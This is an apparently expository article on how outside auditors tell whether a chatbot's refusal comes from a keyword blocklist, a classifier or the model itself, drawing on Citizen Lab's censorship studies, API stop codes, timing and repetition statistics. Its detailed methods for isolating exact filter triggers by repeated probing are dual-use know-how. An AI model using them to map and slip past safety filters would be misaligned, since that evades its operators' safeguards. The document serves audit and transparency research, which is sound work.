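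Knockel and Ruan tested QQMail, the email service of WeChat's owner, Tencent, by sending messages to an address that did not exist. The server replied "Mail content denied" if the text contained a blocked combination and reported an unavailable mailbox if it didn't, so each email worked as a membership query without reaching anyone. The server limited how often they could connect, so they sent one message every 30 seconds. The filter scanned up to 102,400 bytes, enough for about 34,000 Chinese characters. Finding one keyword in a text of that length by bisection takes roughly 30 queries, or 15 minutes.

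### Rules recovered from eight search platforms

Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) applied the isolation method to eight search platforms available in China, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing, and found more than 60,000 rules. Its working model assumed a "list of ordered sequences", in which each entry is one or more keywords that must appear in a given order. For example, the entry Xi + Jinping + gif would block "Xi Jinping gif" but not "gif of Xi Jinping".

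They chose this model because it assumes little. If a platform ignores keyword order, several sequences can still describe its rule, one for each order. An unordered entry with three keywords can therefore show up as six rules, so the number of recovered rules may exceed the number of entries in the blocklist.

A search engine may return nothing when it blocks a query, which is also what happens when no page matches. The researchers therefore built queries that should return results unless the filter blocked them. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the string under test. Pages containing "microsoft" exist, so an empty result meant that the string had triggered the filter. On Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer site, they searched for posts that contained "the" but not the string, because that site's filter reacted even to text that the query excluded.

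Some platforms also used what Citizen Lab calls soft censorship, where a sensitive query returns results only from approved sources such as state media. To detect it, the researchers limited some queries to results from microsoft.com, a site they did not expect to be on any approved list. An empty result showed that the platform was withholding unapproved sources.

Citizen Lab suggests that similar queries could expose censorship in chatbots. In its example, the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked ChatGPT what the religion of the first Jewish president of the United States would be, and ChatGPT replied that this was impossible to predict. A question with a guaranteed answer makes a failure visible, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a language model can produce an evasive reply like this one without any filter. Likewise, asking a chatbot to count the words in a sentence that contains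 "Mara Quill" could reveal a failure without showing whether a filter caused it.

Some platforms returned nothing the first time they received an unusual query and worked normally the second time. A few rules seemed to apply only sometimes, perhaps because different servers had slightly different lists. The researchers therefore isolated each combination two more times over three hours. If a later run gave a shorter combination, they started over with that one. If the combination differed in any other way, they discarded the result.

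Repetition is even more important with a chatbot, because the model samples its replies at random. If each query gives the right answer with probability 0.9, a 20-step bisection has only a 12% chance (0.9^20) of finishing without an error, and one error can lead the search to the wrong part of the text. If the auditor sends each query five times and takes the majority result, that chance rises to about 84%, but the search takes 100 queries.

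The researchers drew their test texts from three sources. They tested 18,863 names of notable people from Wikipedia, of which at least one platform censored 1,054. They also joined 505,903 keywords from other products' blocklists into one long text and sent it in pieces as large as each platform allowed, which produced 60,774 different combinations. Finally, they tested news articles as they were published, and in three months found between 155 and 4,438 further combinations per platform. Some of these referred to events of 2023, but in many cases the researchers couldn't tell whether a rule was new or they had missed it before. Once a text had triggered a rule, they could determine its exact wording, but they had no query that would confirm the list was complete.

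Knowing the exact trigger also prevents wrong guesses about a censor's motives. Citizen Lab found that Weibo censored searches for the English word "potato" only because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana. When a journalist discovered the censorship in 2022, after a heated public conversation between Justin Trudeau and Xi Jinping, it seemed to be about Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname is "little potato". Weibo similarly censored the Hong Kong musical artist DoughBoy because the name contains "ghB", the abbreviation of an illegal drug.

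A list of rules doesn't directly show how much a platform blocks. Baidu had 559 soft rules containing the character for Xi's surname, many of them altered spellings of Xi's name or insults. Bing had only one, but it applied to every query that contained the character, so it affected more searches than all of Baidu's rules combined.

### Why a keyword is not yet evidence of a blocklist

The deletion procedure doesn't test whether a list exists. It starts from a text that the system refuses and removes words until it can't remove any more without ending the refusal. Even if the chatbot's own model generates the refusal, the auditor will end up with a handful of words that form a minimal trigger, though they may not be on any list.

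Some classifiers fit the formula perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives a message one point for each of the words "home", "address", "phone", "school", "car" and "photo", and blocks it at three points. Adding words never lowers the score, so this rule is monotone. Any three of the six words form a minimal trigger, so Angluin's procedure would return a list of 20 three-word entries. That list would predict every result correctly, although the system only adds up points. With 20 words and a threshold of five, the list would have 15,504 entries. If a short scoring rule could replace a very long list of overlapping entries, there is reason to doubt that anyone wrote it as a list.

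An auditor who has isolated a trigger can run three further checks. The first is to put the trigger, here "Mara Quill", into unrelated texts, such as a recipe or a list of paint colors, where the name plays no part in the request. A plain blocklist would block every one. If the chatbot refuses all of 20 such texts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it refuses at least 86% of texts of that kind.

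The auditor can also add text to a refused request that makes it more clearly harmless, such as an explanation that Mara Quill is a character in the user's own novel. A monotone list would still block the message, whatever text is added, but a model that takes the whole request into account might answer it. One addition that reproducibly turns a refusal into an answer is enough to rule out a plain list.

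The auditor can also paraphrase, by asking about "the novelist who wrote" a certain book without giving the name. A list that contains only the name would let this through. An answer counts as evidence only if the chatbot understood whom the question was about, so the auditor should check the reply for correct details. A refusal doesn't rule out a blocklist, because blocklists often include variants. Citizen Lab found many homophones and lookalike spellings of Xi Jinping's name on the lists it recovered. If the chatbot refuses a paraphrase, the auditor can isolate and transplant the trigger in that text too.

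| Mechanism | Trigger in unrelated text | Harmless context added | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blocklist | Refuses | Refuses | Answers, unless the list includes it |
| Blocklist with exceptions | Refuses, unless the text contains an exception | May answer | Answers, unless the list includes it |
| Classifier that scores words | Depends on the other words | May answer if some words lower the score | Depends on the new words |
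| Learned refusal based on meaning | May answer | May answer | Usually refuses |

A learned refusal tied closely to one word could give the same results as a plain blocklist on all three checks. The checks are therefore better at ruling out a plain blocklist than at proving one. Either way, they test the form of the decision and don't identify which component made it.

### When real lists break the model

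A failed check doesn't rule out every kind of list. Knockel and Ruan found 173 keyword combinations that QQMail blocked and 43 combinations that could lift a block. Each exception applied only to certain blocked combinations, and each blocked combination had between zero and 38 known exceptions. Some exceptions were the addresses of link-shortening services, and others were politically sensitive themselves, such as the name of a human rights defender. The researchers could not explain this design. An auditor who saw a blocked message get through after text was added might have concluded that a model was weighing the context, but the behavior fitted an explicit list with exceptions.

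The exceptions also broke the isolation procedure. Suppose a text contains two blocked combinations, and an exception suppresses one of them. If bisection deletes the exception, the suppressed combination becomes active partway through the search. The auditor's earlier conclusions about what the text needs to contain no longer hold, and the result may include superfluous words. Knockel and Ruan solved this by rerunning the procedure on its own output until the output stopped changing.

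They then considered whether a machine-learning system might be judging each message as a whole. If so, adding more text might restore a block that an exception had lifted. They spent five days testing blocked combinations together with their exceptions and other sensitive text, but the added text never restored a block. This supports a list over a system that judges whole messages, though only for the kinds of text they tried.

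Most of Citizen Lab's search results also fit its model, but some from Bing and the shopping site Jingdong did not. Bing censored "89 Tiananmen" and "1989 Tiananmen" but not "989 Tiananmen", although "989 Tiananmen" contains "89 Tiananmen". Jingdong blocked the character for "gun" and a three-character term for a net-shooting gun, but not the last two characters of that term, which still include "gun". A monotone rule can't produce either result. Perhaps these filters split the text into words before looking for matches, as much Chinese text processing must because written Chinese has no spaces. Citizen Lab says only that the surrounding characters sometimes seemed to matter and that it may have undercounted the rules on these two platforms.

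The method also tends to miss rules that require an exact match, because it isolates each trigger from a longer text that contains it. Weibo, for example, censored one hashtag but not longer hashtags that began with it. Citizen Lab describes its results as "not statistical inferences, approximations, or in any way probabilistic". That is fair if the platform follows the assumed model, but if it doesn't, the method can return a precise rule that is wrong.

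Some of the evidence for lists came from a different kind of test. Baidu allowed different sets of approved websites for different sensitive names. When a query contained two such names, the researchers found that the same name determined the set whichever came first in the query. A program that goes through a stored list and stops at the first match would behave this way. This is stronger evidence of a list than a keyword alone, because a system that judged the query as a whole would have no obvious reason to do the same. Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users*, also conducted from outside the company, reports that one of WeChat's image filters does not use machine learning to classify what a picture shows.

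Bing's complete blocks suggest what the procedure returns when a classifier does the blocking. The procedure found only four rules for these blocks. One was the word "you" three times, followed by an obscene phrase beginning with "your". Another had "Taiwan" at both ends and sexual terms in between. Bing's notice said that a mandatory safe-search filter had blocked the results, and the researchers suspected a machine-learning classifier trained to detect sexual queries. They treated the four rules as artifacts and excluded them from their analysis. Microsoft had not confirmed their suspicion, and four examples are too few to show what a classifier's triggers generally look like.

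*Missing Links* also says that its researchers had not previously seen machine learning used for real-time political censorship, probably because such a system would need to raise few false alarms and keep up with what was sensitive each day. That 2023 judgment was about political topics on Chinese platforms. It gives little reason to expect that a chatbot's refusal comes from a blocklist, since OpenAI and Anthropic both now run classifiers on conversations in real time.

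Repeating the isolation in a different order can help expose a classifier. Citizen Lab's code, *censored keyword isolation*, comes in variants that may return different keyword combinations if a text contains more than one. If the refusals come from a blocklist, each result should be an entry on the list and should also trigger a refusal in other texts. If they come from a classifier that adds up small contributions, the search stops at a set of words that keeps the score above the threshold, and a different order can leave a different set. This could explain the repeated "you" in Bing's results. But if a classifier gives nearly all its weight to one name, the search would return that name every time, as it would with a blocklist.

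## Signs that a separate filter, not the model, refused

An auditor who has isolated "Mara Quill" as a trigger still doesn't know which component reacts to it, but the way the refusal arrives can help identify it. An external filter stops the message instead of writing a reply token by token, so it may leave five signs: an error or stop code, a canned refusal (a fixed text returned word for word to different inputs), a reply that breaks off partway, an unusually fast response, and identical results when the query is repeated. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others, because a model's own refusal can show most of them too.

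### Error and stop codes

Besides text, an API returns an HTTP status, a number that shows whether the request succeeded. Most language-model APIs also return a stop code that shows why the text ended.

Anthropic documents three kinds of refusal for its API. If a classifier intervenes, the response has status 200 (success) and the stop code "refusal". If the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error with status 400. If the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A monitoring program that counted only errors would therefore miss every classifier refusal.

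Another Anthropic guide, on billing for Claude Fable 5, contradicts part of this. Anthropic writes there that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both carry the stop code "refusal", and that the policy category field identifies the classifier. An auditor should therefore check for a category and not rely on the stop code alone.

Google's codes can be more specific. *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for its cloud API, lists the code BLOCKLIST for a prompt that contains a term from a "terminology blocklist". It lists other codes for safety filters, suspected jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's limits) and Model Armor, a Google filtering product. If a chatbot returned BLOCKLIST for "Who is Mara Quill?", the code would show that a blocklist filter had blocked the prompt because it contained a listed term.

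Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide to the Gemini text models, lists only three codes for a rejected prompt. PROHIBITED_CONTENT usually means child sexual abuse material. OTHER and a code for "unspecified" leave the cause open, and the language of the prompt can be enough to trigger OTHER. A blocklist could therefore have rejected a prompt even if the BLOCKLIST code doesn't appear. The adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they can't cause a refusal in a product that keeps the default.

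An error from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service can show whether a blocklist or a classifier blocked a request. Microsoft says the service runs prompts and replies through several classification models, and customers can add their own blocklists. In an example on Microsoft's community site, a request failed with status 400, and the error listed a customer's blocklist named "ChineseBlockList" as the cause. The error also included safe ratings for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which rules out those classifiers. In the same example, the service delivered a reply with the note "The contents are not filtered", so a missing block code can mean that a filter didn't run, not that it approved the text.

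When Azure's filter blocks the model's reply rather than the prompt, the API returns HTTP status 200 with a `finish_reason` of "content_filter", according to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's streaming guide.

| API | Filter blocks the prompt | Filter blocks the reply | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code "refusal" with a policy category and no text | The same code after partial text | Ordinary text, though one guide gives it the code "refusal" too |
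| Google Gemini | A block reason, such as PROHIBITED_CONTENT or OTHER | A stop code, such as SAFETY, with the text removed | Ordinary text with the code for a normal ending |
| Azure OpenAI | Status 400 with a result for each filter | Status 200 with the code "content_filter" | Ordinary text with the code for a normal ending |

Token counts don't reliably show whether the model had begun a reply. In Google's examples, the total count equals the prompt's count whether a filter rejects the prompt or blocks the reply. Billing can be more informative. Anthropic charges for tokens streamed before a block. If the block comes before any output, Anthropic charges only when the classifier concerns biology, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or the development of frontier language models.

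Some failures only look like refusals. Anthropic's API returns status 429 when a customer sends too many requests and 500 when a server fails. Claude also sometimes returns an empty reply marked as a normal ending, usually after using a tool.

A code that identifies a filter is the strongest of the five signs, but it is still the company's own account of what happened. It also covers only the layer that issued it. If the business behind the Mara Quill chatbot put its own blocklist in front of Azure, Azure would never receive the blocked messages and would return no code for them.

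### Signals that never reach the screen

App users rarely see any of these codes. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured how much information is not shown on screen in five Chinese chatbot services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions and wrote each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, an automated browser typed all 240 versions into each service five times, using a new chat for every question, for a total of 6,000 tests.

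The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service, so that they could compare what the server sent with what the page displayed. This is still black-box access, because it uses only data that any user's computer receives. All five services blocked some questions on input and some replies on output, but they signaled it differently:

| Service | Sign of an input block | Sign of an output block | Versions blocked at least once, of 240 |
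|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Pop-up suggesting a new topic; no search or reply begins | Complete reply arrives, but the page shows only part of it | 186 |
| Kimi | Content-filter message in place of a reply | Content-filter message interrupts the reply | 117 |
| DeepSeek | Content-filter code in place of a reply | Reply ends with a content-filter code | 88 |
| Qwen | Status 400 and the label "input" | Error with the label "output" | 62 |
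| Doubao | Fixed apology and a pop-up | Reply breaks off, then fixed apology and a pop-up | 14 |

The totals include blocks at a third point. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes searched the web, sent the results to the browser and then blocked the question before any reply began.

When DeepSeek's input filter blocked a question, the page showed a refusal with no warning or pop-up. An output block or a refusal written by the model could look the same, so the researchers needed the network traffic, not just screenshots, to tell which it was. The services have changed their software since, so these signals may no longer apply, but the same problem can arise with any app that displays every refusal the same way.

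Ablove and colleagues also tested what triggered the input filters. They picked out names and other sensitive terms from each blocked question and sent the service every combination of them. Every question blocked on input, or on Baidu-Chat before the search, contained at least one combination that caused a block by itself. This is consistent with a blocklist but, as with keyword isolation in general, doesn't prove that one exists.

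Qwen's input filter blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English, although the service usually answered both in Chinese. This is a further hint that the filter responds to wording rather than meaning. A filter that responded to meaning would be less likely to treat translations differently, unless its developers had trained it mainly on English.

### Canned refusals

If a chatbot gives the same refusal word for word to very different questions, it is natural to suspect a stored text. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, built this idea into a large measurement. They used descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models, which had received the request "Tell me about" followed by a name in the official languages of the United Nations. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals, or roughly 5,200. The researchers defined three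 kinds:

- An error refusal is a moderation-related error in place of a reply.
- A canned refusal is a refusal whose exact text appears in at least n responses, where n is a number the researchers choose.
- A generated refusal is any other reply that a second language model labels as a refusal after comparing it with the person's Wikipedia page.

Noels and colleagues assume that error and canned refusals occur because the prompt or the reply triggered a moderation rule, and that generated refusals come from the model's training. The first assumption is reasonable for errors, which a language model can't produce by writing text, but much weaker for canned refusals.

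Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, give the main reason for doubt. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified how the models refused. GPT-4o, which Noels and colleagues had also included, gave 144 refusals without any explanation, and 72% of these (about 104) read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Unless n were larger than that, the repeated-text rule would count all the identical refusals as canned and attribute them to a moderation rule.

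GPT-4o's weights are secret, so a filter might have produced that sentence. But a common variant differed only by the word "but", which is easier to explain if a model generated the sentence than if a program inserted stored text. The open-weight model Llama 3.1 is a clearer case. Its 8-billion-parameter version mostly refused with "I can't fulfill that request", sometimes replacing "fulfill" with "accommodate" or adding an offer of other help. The larger version's refusals also had a fixed form. Li and colleagues reached these models through the broker OpenRouter, so a hosting company could in theory have added a filter. But they recorded no blocks by the service for any open-weight model, and a filter that inserts stored text would probably return the same wording each time.

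A model can repeat a refusal word for word even when it draws every token at random. Suppose training has made one refusal so common that each of its ten tokens has a probability of 97% once the model begins it. The model will then produce the whole sentence about 74% of the time (0.97^10). A system prompt can have the same effect if it tells the model exactly which words to use when it declines.

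The Chinese services provide an even closer match. Ablove and colleagues found refusals that arrived with none of the traffic signals for a block, and they concluded that the models had written them. Each refusal had the same wording every time it occurred. DeepSeek produced one of them 36 times, an apology that described it as an AI assistant that gives "helpful and harmless responses". Yet on average, the questions that drew these refusals did so in only about three of five runs. A rule based on repeated text would have attributed all of these refusals to a filter.

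On Doubao, the filter and the model refused in similar words. The filter's fixed text was "Sorry, I can't answer your question", while one of the model's refusals began "I can't answer this question". An auditor who didn't know the filter's exact text could easily put the two refusals in the same category.

The wording of a refusal is more informative with recent models. In Li and colleagues' tests, 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, compared with 9% for the newer GPT-5.3, which usually explained what was wrong with the request. If a model normally explains its refusals, a short refusal with the same wording every time stands out. On APIs, though, a filter block may come with no text at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 each returned empty or safety-flagged responses to 19 of Li and colleagues' 200 prompts.

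Varied wording is better evidence against a separate filter. If each refusal mentions details of the request, a language model must have written it. It may not be the model the user selected, because a filter could have passed the message to another model that then refused.

### Replies that break off

A reply that stops mid-sentence suggests an output filter, which can cut off the text at any point. A model that had learned to refuse would normally write a sentence declining to continue, even if it stopped partway through an answer.

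When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the network traffic contained a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. This is about as direct as outside evidence can be, because it shows that the model answered and something else removed the answer. An auditor can get similar evidence by recording the screen, since text on Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes appeared briefly before an error message replaced it.

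Ordinary causes can also cut a reply short. The text may reach a length limit, fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) or contain a string at which the developer has told the API to stop. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate stop code for each of these, but an app's user sees only that the ending is missing. A slow browser can have the same effect. Baidu-Chat's page sometimes showed only a word or two of a complete reply, but Ablove and colleagues ruled out a slow browser because this happened repeatedly with particular questions. An auditor can check whether length is the cause by asking for an equally long text on a harmless subject. If the chatbot finishes its biography of another novelist but repeatedly stops partway through Mara Quill's, length is not the cause.

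Where the text stops doesn't reliably show what triggered the filter. In one of Azure's streaming modes, the block signal may come up to about 1,000 characters away from the offending passage. On DeepSeek and Qwen, interrupted replies were on average almost as long as complete ones, while Kimi's were clearly shorter. An auditor who assumes the last visible words triggered the filter could test the wrong words.

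Output filters don't always leave a fragment of the blocked reply. Google's filters delete the text, so only the stop code shows the caller that the model had begun to answer. When Doubao's output filter blocked a reply, the reply broke off and a fixed apology followed as if it were part of the text, so only the accompanying pop-up distinguished the block from the model's own refusal.

### Speed

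An input filter can respond quickly because the model doesn't run. In the test system described in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), for example, a filter that blocks a prompt returns its fixed text, and the model never receives the prompt. Qwen's service likewise rejected blocked questions before opening the connection that would have carried a reply.

A model's own refusal is also quick because it is short. If a model needs half a second to begin and then writes 50 tokens per second, its ten-token refusal takes 0.7 seconds and its 500-token answer takes 10.5. The auditor should therefore measure the time until the first word appears, or compare the refusal with a harmless reply of the same length, such as the answer to "Name ten colors." If the refusal regularly arrives in 0.1 seconds and the list of colors takes 0.7, the model probably didn't write the refusal.

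Even a fast refusal may not come from a filter, because the service may have returned a stored refusal or sent the message to a smaller, faster model. A filter's refusal can also be slow, since an output filter has to wait for the model to write something, and a service that searches the web before it blocks a question will also take longer. Network delays and busy servers add noise, so a single measurement has little value.

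Whether a refusal arrives in pieces or all at once can be a more useful sign than how long it takes. All five services that Ablove and colleagues studied normally sent replies in small pieces as the model produced them. Doubao sent its filter's apology in one piece, and Baidu-Chat did the same with refusals that followed a web search. Arriving all at once is weaker evidence of a filter when the refusal is only a few words long, because a service might also send a model's reply that short in one piece.

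### Identical results on repetition

An input filter with a fixed rule gives the same result every time, while a model that samples its words may refuse a question on one try and answer it on the next. In measurements from China, the input filters on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the affected questions in all five runs. Qwen's filter blocked 33 question versions in every run, 165 blocks in total. Baidu-Chat had only one input block, which is weak evidence either way. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same consistency as the four Chinese services.

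The harder question is how often a model would be equally consistent. If it refuses a question with probability p and the tries are independent, it refuses k times in a row with probability p^k:

| Probability that the model refuses once | 5 refusals in 5 tries | 20 in 20 | 165 in 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 4 in 100,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 3 in 100 million |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 19% |
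| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 85% |

Five refusals in a row are weak evidence of a filter. A model that refuses 90% of the time will produce them 59% of the time, so the result favors a perfectly consistent filter over that model by a factor of only 1/0.59, or about 1.7. Such a model would almost never produce Qwen's record, but a model that refuses 99% of the time would match it about one time in five. An auditor needs 299 consecutive refusals to conclude with 95% confidence that the refusal probability is above 0.99. Even that result doesn't identify a filter, because a thoroughly trained model may refuse some requests nearly always. For Qwen, the status code and the "input" label identified the filter, rather than the repetition.

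The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which several common chatbot features, such as caching, can prevent. A service that caches stores its reply to a question and returns it when the same question comes again. If Qwen had cached its first refusal of each question, the 165 results would include only 33 independent ones. A model with p = 0.9 would then produce the whole record with probability 0.9^33, or 3%, instead of 3 in 100 million. Ablove and colleagues made at most one run per service per day, which makes caching less likely but doesn't exclude it. An auditor can reduce the problem further by changing an irrelevant detail, such as a greeting, in each try.

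Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, also affects how consistently a model refuses. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. If the word that begins a refusal has a probability of 51% and the word that begins an answer has 49%, the model will refuse every time, although at a normal setting it would refuse only about half the time. API customers can often choose the temperature, but app users usually can't see it. Some APIs can also report the probability of each token the model wrote. Google's format has a field for this, and when the service fills it in, the auditor can read how likely the opening words of a refusal were instead of estimating it from hundreds of tries.

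Repeating a question within one conversation is even worse, because the earlier refusal becomes part of the input. Anthropic warns that after a classifier refusal, further messages will keep failing until the developer removes or rephrases the message that caused it, or clears the conversation, so five such failures would count as one observation.

Trying many questions a few times each is more informative than trying one question many times. A model's refusal probability should differ between questions, so an auditor would expect it to refuse some of them two or three times in five. Qwen's input filter blocked each question either every time or never. The refusals that Ablove and colleagues attributed to the models themselves occurred in an average of three tries out of five. At that rate, five refusals in five tries would have a probability of only 8%, so even a short run on those services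 would have been useful evidence.

Irregular results, on the other hand, don't show that the model refused. Of 349 cases in which a service's output filter blocked a question at least once, only 29 (8%) were blocked in all five runs. The filter's rule may have stayed the same, but the model wrote a new reply each time, and only some replies contained whatever the filter looked for. Suppose the chatbot in the Mara Quill example has an output blocklist with her name on it, and the model mentions her in 60% of its answers to a question about recent novels. The product will then refuse that question 60% of the time and refuse it five times in a row only 8% of the time, as would a model with p = 0.6.

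The questions that the output filters blocked most regularly support this explanation. DeepSeek blocked its replies to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in every language, and nearly any correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. An auditor can likewise choose questions that force a suspected word into the reply. If refusals then become regular, an output filter is a likely cause, though a model that avoids the word would also refuse more often.

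### How often the filter is responsible

Even if an auditor knows that a product has a filter, the model behind it may have produced a given refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted both kinds of refusal in a system they built by placing WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful requests, in front of two open-weight models. They sent sets of 100 harmful prompts in disguised form. When the classifier received the text as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 prompts in each set, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The filter therefore produced 41–45% of all refusals. In other set-ups, where the filter received different text, its share was 0% or 99%.

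These shares divide refusals between the filter and the model, but they don't measure how many refusals the filter added. The models never received the 28 to 30 blocked prompts and might have refused many of them too. The figures also come from small models and deliberately disguised requests, so they don't carry over to a commercial chatbot. They do show that a filter's presence is a poor reason to attribute any particular refusal to it.

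How likely it is that a filter refused depends on the share of refusals the filter causes overall, as well as on the other signs. Repeated refusals are weaker evidence of a filter when the model itself refuses consistently. Suppose a filter causes 43% of a product's refusals and always gives the same result for the same question, and an auditor gets five refusals in five tries. If the model typically refuses such questions with probability 0.9, the chance that the filter was responsible rises only to 56%, compared with 91% if the model's refusal probability is 0.6.

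Zhang and colleagues could count the blocks exactly because they knew the filter's fixed text and searched for it word for word. Looser matching would have counted some of the models' own refusals as blocks. An outsider has to infer the fixed text. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) used HTTP responses, wording and timing together to separate filter blocks from model refusals on new prompts, with an average F1 score of 98%. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the real blocks and raises few false alarms.

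Combining signs helps most when they have different causes. A cached refusal, for example, is fast, uses the same wording each time and recurs on every try, so it shows three of the five signs even if a model originally wrote it. Because caching alone can explain all three, they are weaker evidence of a separate filter than a single status code that identifies the blocklist.

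## Comparing the same model through different access routes

If an auditor's question about Mara Quill is refused in a chatbot app, the auditor can often send it to the same model another way. The model may be available through the developer's API or another company's servers, and if the developer has published the weights, the auditor can run a copy. If only the software around the model differs, any difference in refusals must come from that software. This comparison works even when an app displays every refusal identically. However, the model or its settings can change on either route without any visible sign.

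A second route also allows a calculation that repeated queries on one route don't. The refusal probability of a product is p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − b), where a and b belong to the input and output filters and m to the model. Suppose the app refuses a question with probability p₁ and a route without filters refuses it with probability p₂, so that p₂ = m. Then

(1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂).

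If the app refuses 90% of the time and the unfiltered model 40%, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The filters therefore stop about 83% of the attempts that the model would have answered. If the unfiltered model always refuses, the formula divides by zero. A filter may still exist, but the auditor can detect it only with a question that the unfiltered model sometimes answers.

Estimating the refusal probability on each route requires repeated tries. An auditor needs about 90 tries per route to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% refusal rate from a 30% one at the usual 5% significance level.

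### What has to stay the same

The comparison assumes that both routes use the same weights, system prompt and sampling settings, and that the tests run at the same time. Most of these assumptions can easily fail. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners.

Two access routes that offer a model under the same name may not serve the same weights. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting, and that the fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%. Companies that host other developers' models may also quantize them (round the weights to save memory), which can change some replies.

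System prompts often differ too, since an app normally adds one and an API call may have none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports some regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic addressed them largely by updating the system prompt of its own app. An auditor who compared the app with the API on this subject might therefore find a difference caused by the system prompt rather than by a filter.

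The temperature can differ as well, and apps rarely show it, although it affects how consistently a model refuses.

Even a few days between tests can affect the comparison. Within two days of Fable 5's release, Anthropic had changed how its safeguard against frontier AI development behaved. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned in July, after a suspension, with the same name but a new classifier. An auditor who tested the app in June and the API in July would have been comparing different filters as well as different routes.

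### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An outsider can test the assumption about the model statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many replies to the same prompts from two endpoints (addresses where a service accepts queries) and ask whether both sets could come from the same probability distribution. They measure the distance between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy,

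MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are replies from one endpoint, y and y′ are replies from the other, and k measures how similar two replies are, for example by counting the positions at which they match. If the endpoints behave identically, replies are as similar across endpoints as within one, and the distance is zero. To judge whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original ones.

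Comparing refusal rates is a special case. If k is 1 when two replies are both refusals or both answers, and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to 2(p₁ − p₂)². The full test also compares the wording of replies, so it can detect a changed model even on questions that neither endpoint refuses.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as quantization about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced a different distribution of outputs from Meta's published weights.

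A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because a different system prompt or temperature also changes the replies. Even if the replies to harmless questions match, a different model may be receiving the sensitive ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text are weak when a provider substitutes another model for some requests at random. Token probabilities provide stronger evidence, but many APIs don't return them. Routing by topic is even harder to detect than random substitution, since the test may never include a message that triggers it.

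### Web against API for Gemini and ChatGPT

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared web and API replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The researchers wrote 100 statements, 20 in each of five categories: religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other sensitive subjects such as drugs and violence. During one week in October 2025, one researcher sent every statement from California to both models by both routes, producing 400 replies.

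The best-known figures from this work are easy to misread. According to the abstract, the judge GPT-4o found that web replies were "moderated 18% of the time" for both products, compared with 9% of API replies for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. But GPT-4o was comparing pairs of replies, and these percentages count how often it considered one reply *more* moderated than the other. It judged most of the remaining pairs equally moderated. A second language model and a pair of human annotators made the same comparison:

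| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

All three comparisons suggest that the web versions are stricter, but only Claude's counts are clearly beyond chance. If each unequal pair were equally likely to show either route as stricter, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the third comparison's 18 to 13 would occur 47% of the time.

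The judges also disagreed about individual pairs. Claude matched the human judgment on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. On moderation, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.04 and 0.28 for every combination of judges. A separate classifier that rated each reply by itself found the opposite pattern for Gemini, labeling 89% of API replies and 78% of web replies as moderated. For ChatGPT, it labeled 26% of API replies and 86% of web replies as moderated.

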